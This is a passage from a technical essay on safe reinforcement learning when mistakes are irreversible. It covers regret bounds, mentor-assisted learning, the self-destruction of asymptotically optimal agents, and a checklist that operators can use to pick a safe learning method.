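The effective length of the run is n = 1/(1−γ). Regret is of order n^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order n^(1/4). For n = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10 before including the omitted factors, which are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that each lose about 1 unit of reward, the regret bound becomes informative only when n exceeds about 64 million, even ignoring its unspecified constant.

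The learner can also discard the true hypothesis by mistake and then enter a trap. The proof accounts for this with a term proportional to Nη, but η shrinks only like n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, η is still of order 0.1, which is far too large for a machine that must not fail.

### Learning from a mentor's answers

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make survival the objective. In each round, the learner observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who then chooses the action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the learner never observes these probabilities. Their product over all rounds is the chance of surviving the whole run, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's.

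Access to a mentor is not enough by itself to keep a learner safe. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the mentor always takes it, so the mentor is certain to survive. An answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. A learner that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. If a wrong guess has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of being fatal, the learner's chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

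Plaut and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. They avoid this result with two assumptions:

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the learner copies the mentor's action from another situation, the risk changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations.
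- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It belongs to a known class of policies simple enough for ordinary online learning. For some classes, the situations must also be spread out rather than concentrated on a few points.

The algorithm usually follows a policy that agrees well with the mentor's past answers, and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a similar situation. The first rule limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the harm from each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if a single number describes the situation, a million rounds lead to about 100 mistakes that each add a risk of 0.0001, or 1% in total.

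The figures get worse quickly when a situation takes more numbers to describe. These are the rates for a million rounds:

| Numbers per situation, m | Added risk of catastrophe, T^(−1/(2m+1)) | Share of rounds with a question, T^(−1/(4m+2)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 5 | 28% | 53% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

The method therefore suits problems in which one or two features determine what is safe. Some assumption about similarity is necessary because, if every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding every mistake is impossible even for some learnable classes.

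In the 2024 model, the only lasting effect of an action is catastrophe. The paper left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, even with infinitely many states, provided the learner can transfer knowledge between similar states. Both regret and the number of questions then grow more slowly than T. Because an early fatal error loses reward proportional to T compared with a policy that survives, the regret bound also requires the probability of such an error to shrink towards zero.

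The strength of a guarantee again depends on the comparison policy. The 2024 paper compares the learner with its mentor, so if the mentor never takes the bold action, the learner has no regret for avoiding it, even in the harmless world. Kosoy compares the learner with the best policy, so the advisor has to act optimally at least some of the time.

### Why an agent that becomes optimal everywhere destroys itself

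An operator might settle for asymptotic optimality, a weaker goal than low regret. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Even an agent in a trap meets this requirement, because no policy could do better from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that is asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate, provided the agent plans over a bounded horizon.

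Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this guarantee is dangerous. Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some manoeuvre 1,000 times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps returning.
2. Another environment could produce exactly the same history but pay the maximum reward forever after attempt 1,001. In that environment the agent would stay far below the optimum, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
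3. The agent must therefore keep trying every manoeuvre in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of them destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1% per attempt, its chance of surviving 300 attempts is below 5%, and the chance falls to zero as the attempts continue.

The agent avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent receiving such reward would have no reason to explore.

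One alternative is an agent that stops exploring when the likely gain no longer outweighs the loss. In an example from the paper, the first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent has good reason to try the second action at the start. But if it tries that action at step 100 and gets 0, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455 per step, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent reasonably stops trying. If the change then comes at step 200, the agent loses half the available reward from then on.

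Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. Mentee is idealized because it keeps beliefs about every environment a computer could simulate. An approximate version outperformed both its mentor and asymptotically optimal agents in a simple environment with irreversible mistakes.

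### Which worst cases an operator can rule out

The argument of Cohen and colleagues relies on very strange environments. An engineer who knows that a motor's behaviour doesn't change without a cause can dismiss the possibility that overheating it for the 1,001st time will bring endless reward. The theorem also gives no time by which the agent will be destroyed. It is a good reason not to demand optimality in every conceivable environment, but it doesn't show that a learner with a narrower model is bound to be destroyed.

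The impossibility result of Plaut and colleagues depends on a mentor whose policy becomes more complicated as the run gets longer, so it doesn't apply to a mentor who follows a few stable rules.

The two-world example is harder to dismiss because both worlds are plausible. Reducing the list of possible environments to two doesn't help if the learner can't tell them apart safely. It needs one of these kinds of structure:

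- **Similarity between states or actions.** If the bold action is driving at 60 km/h, the car can approach that speed in small steps and watch how much its wheels slip. This works only if the danger grows gradually and the car can measure it before it crashes.
- **Reversible actions.** If the bold action only puts the machine out of service for 20 rounds, finding out costs about 10 in reward, however long the run is. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. Kosoy warns that algorithms with permanent random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.
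- **Known dynamics.** A reliable model shows whether the bold action leads to failure. The designer can then calculate the maximal safe set, and a perfect shield for it causes no lasting loss.

### What to do without a certified baseline

An operator can work through these questions in order and stop at the first one that offers a solution.

1. **Is a violation tolerable?** If it only costs money or time, use a method that tolerates some violations. CV-OPS makes sense for very long runs with a large Slater margin, and WC-OPS or OptCMDP for shorter runs or when the margin may be zero.
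2. **Is there a policy that does nothing dangerous?** Stradi and colleagues point out that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint, such as leaving a machine switched off. Check its cost and margin from existing records or supervised runs. It can then serve as the baseline for S-OPS or MA-OPS if the limit is on expected cost. If no failure is acceptable, it can serve as a fallback, but the shield still needs a way to certify other actions.
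3. **Is there a reliable model?** If so, calculate a safe set and train behind a shield. If the model is only partly reliable, use the shield where the model is good and block everything else.
4. **Can a competent person answer enough questions?** At one question a minute, 100,000 questions take more than 200 eight-hour days. The mentor must also be safe, because the learner inherits the mentor's risk.
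5. **Can a test be made reversible?** A lower speed, a safety harness or an expendable copy of the machine can turn a fatal mistake into an affordable one. The test must resemble real use closely enough for its result to carry over.

If every answer is no, the system shouldn't learn by trial and error while in operation. The operator can keep the unknown action blocked and work out what a separate test would be worth. In the first example, with 10,000 rounds ahead and an even chance that the bold action is harmless, a conclusive test is worth up to 0.5 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 2,500 in reward.
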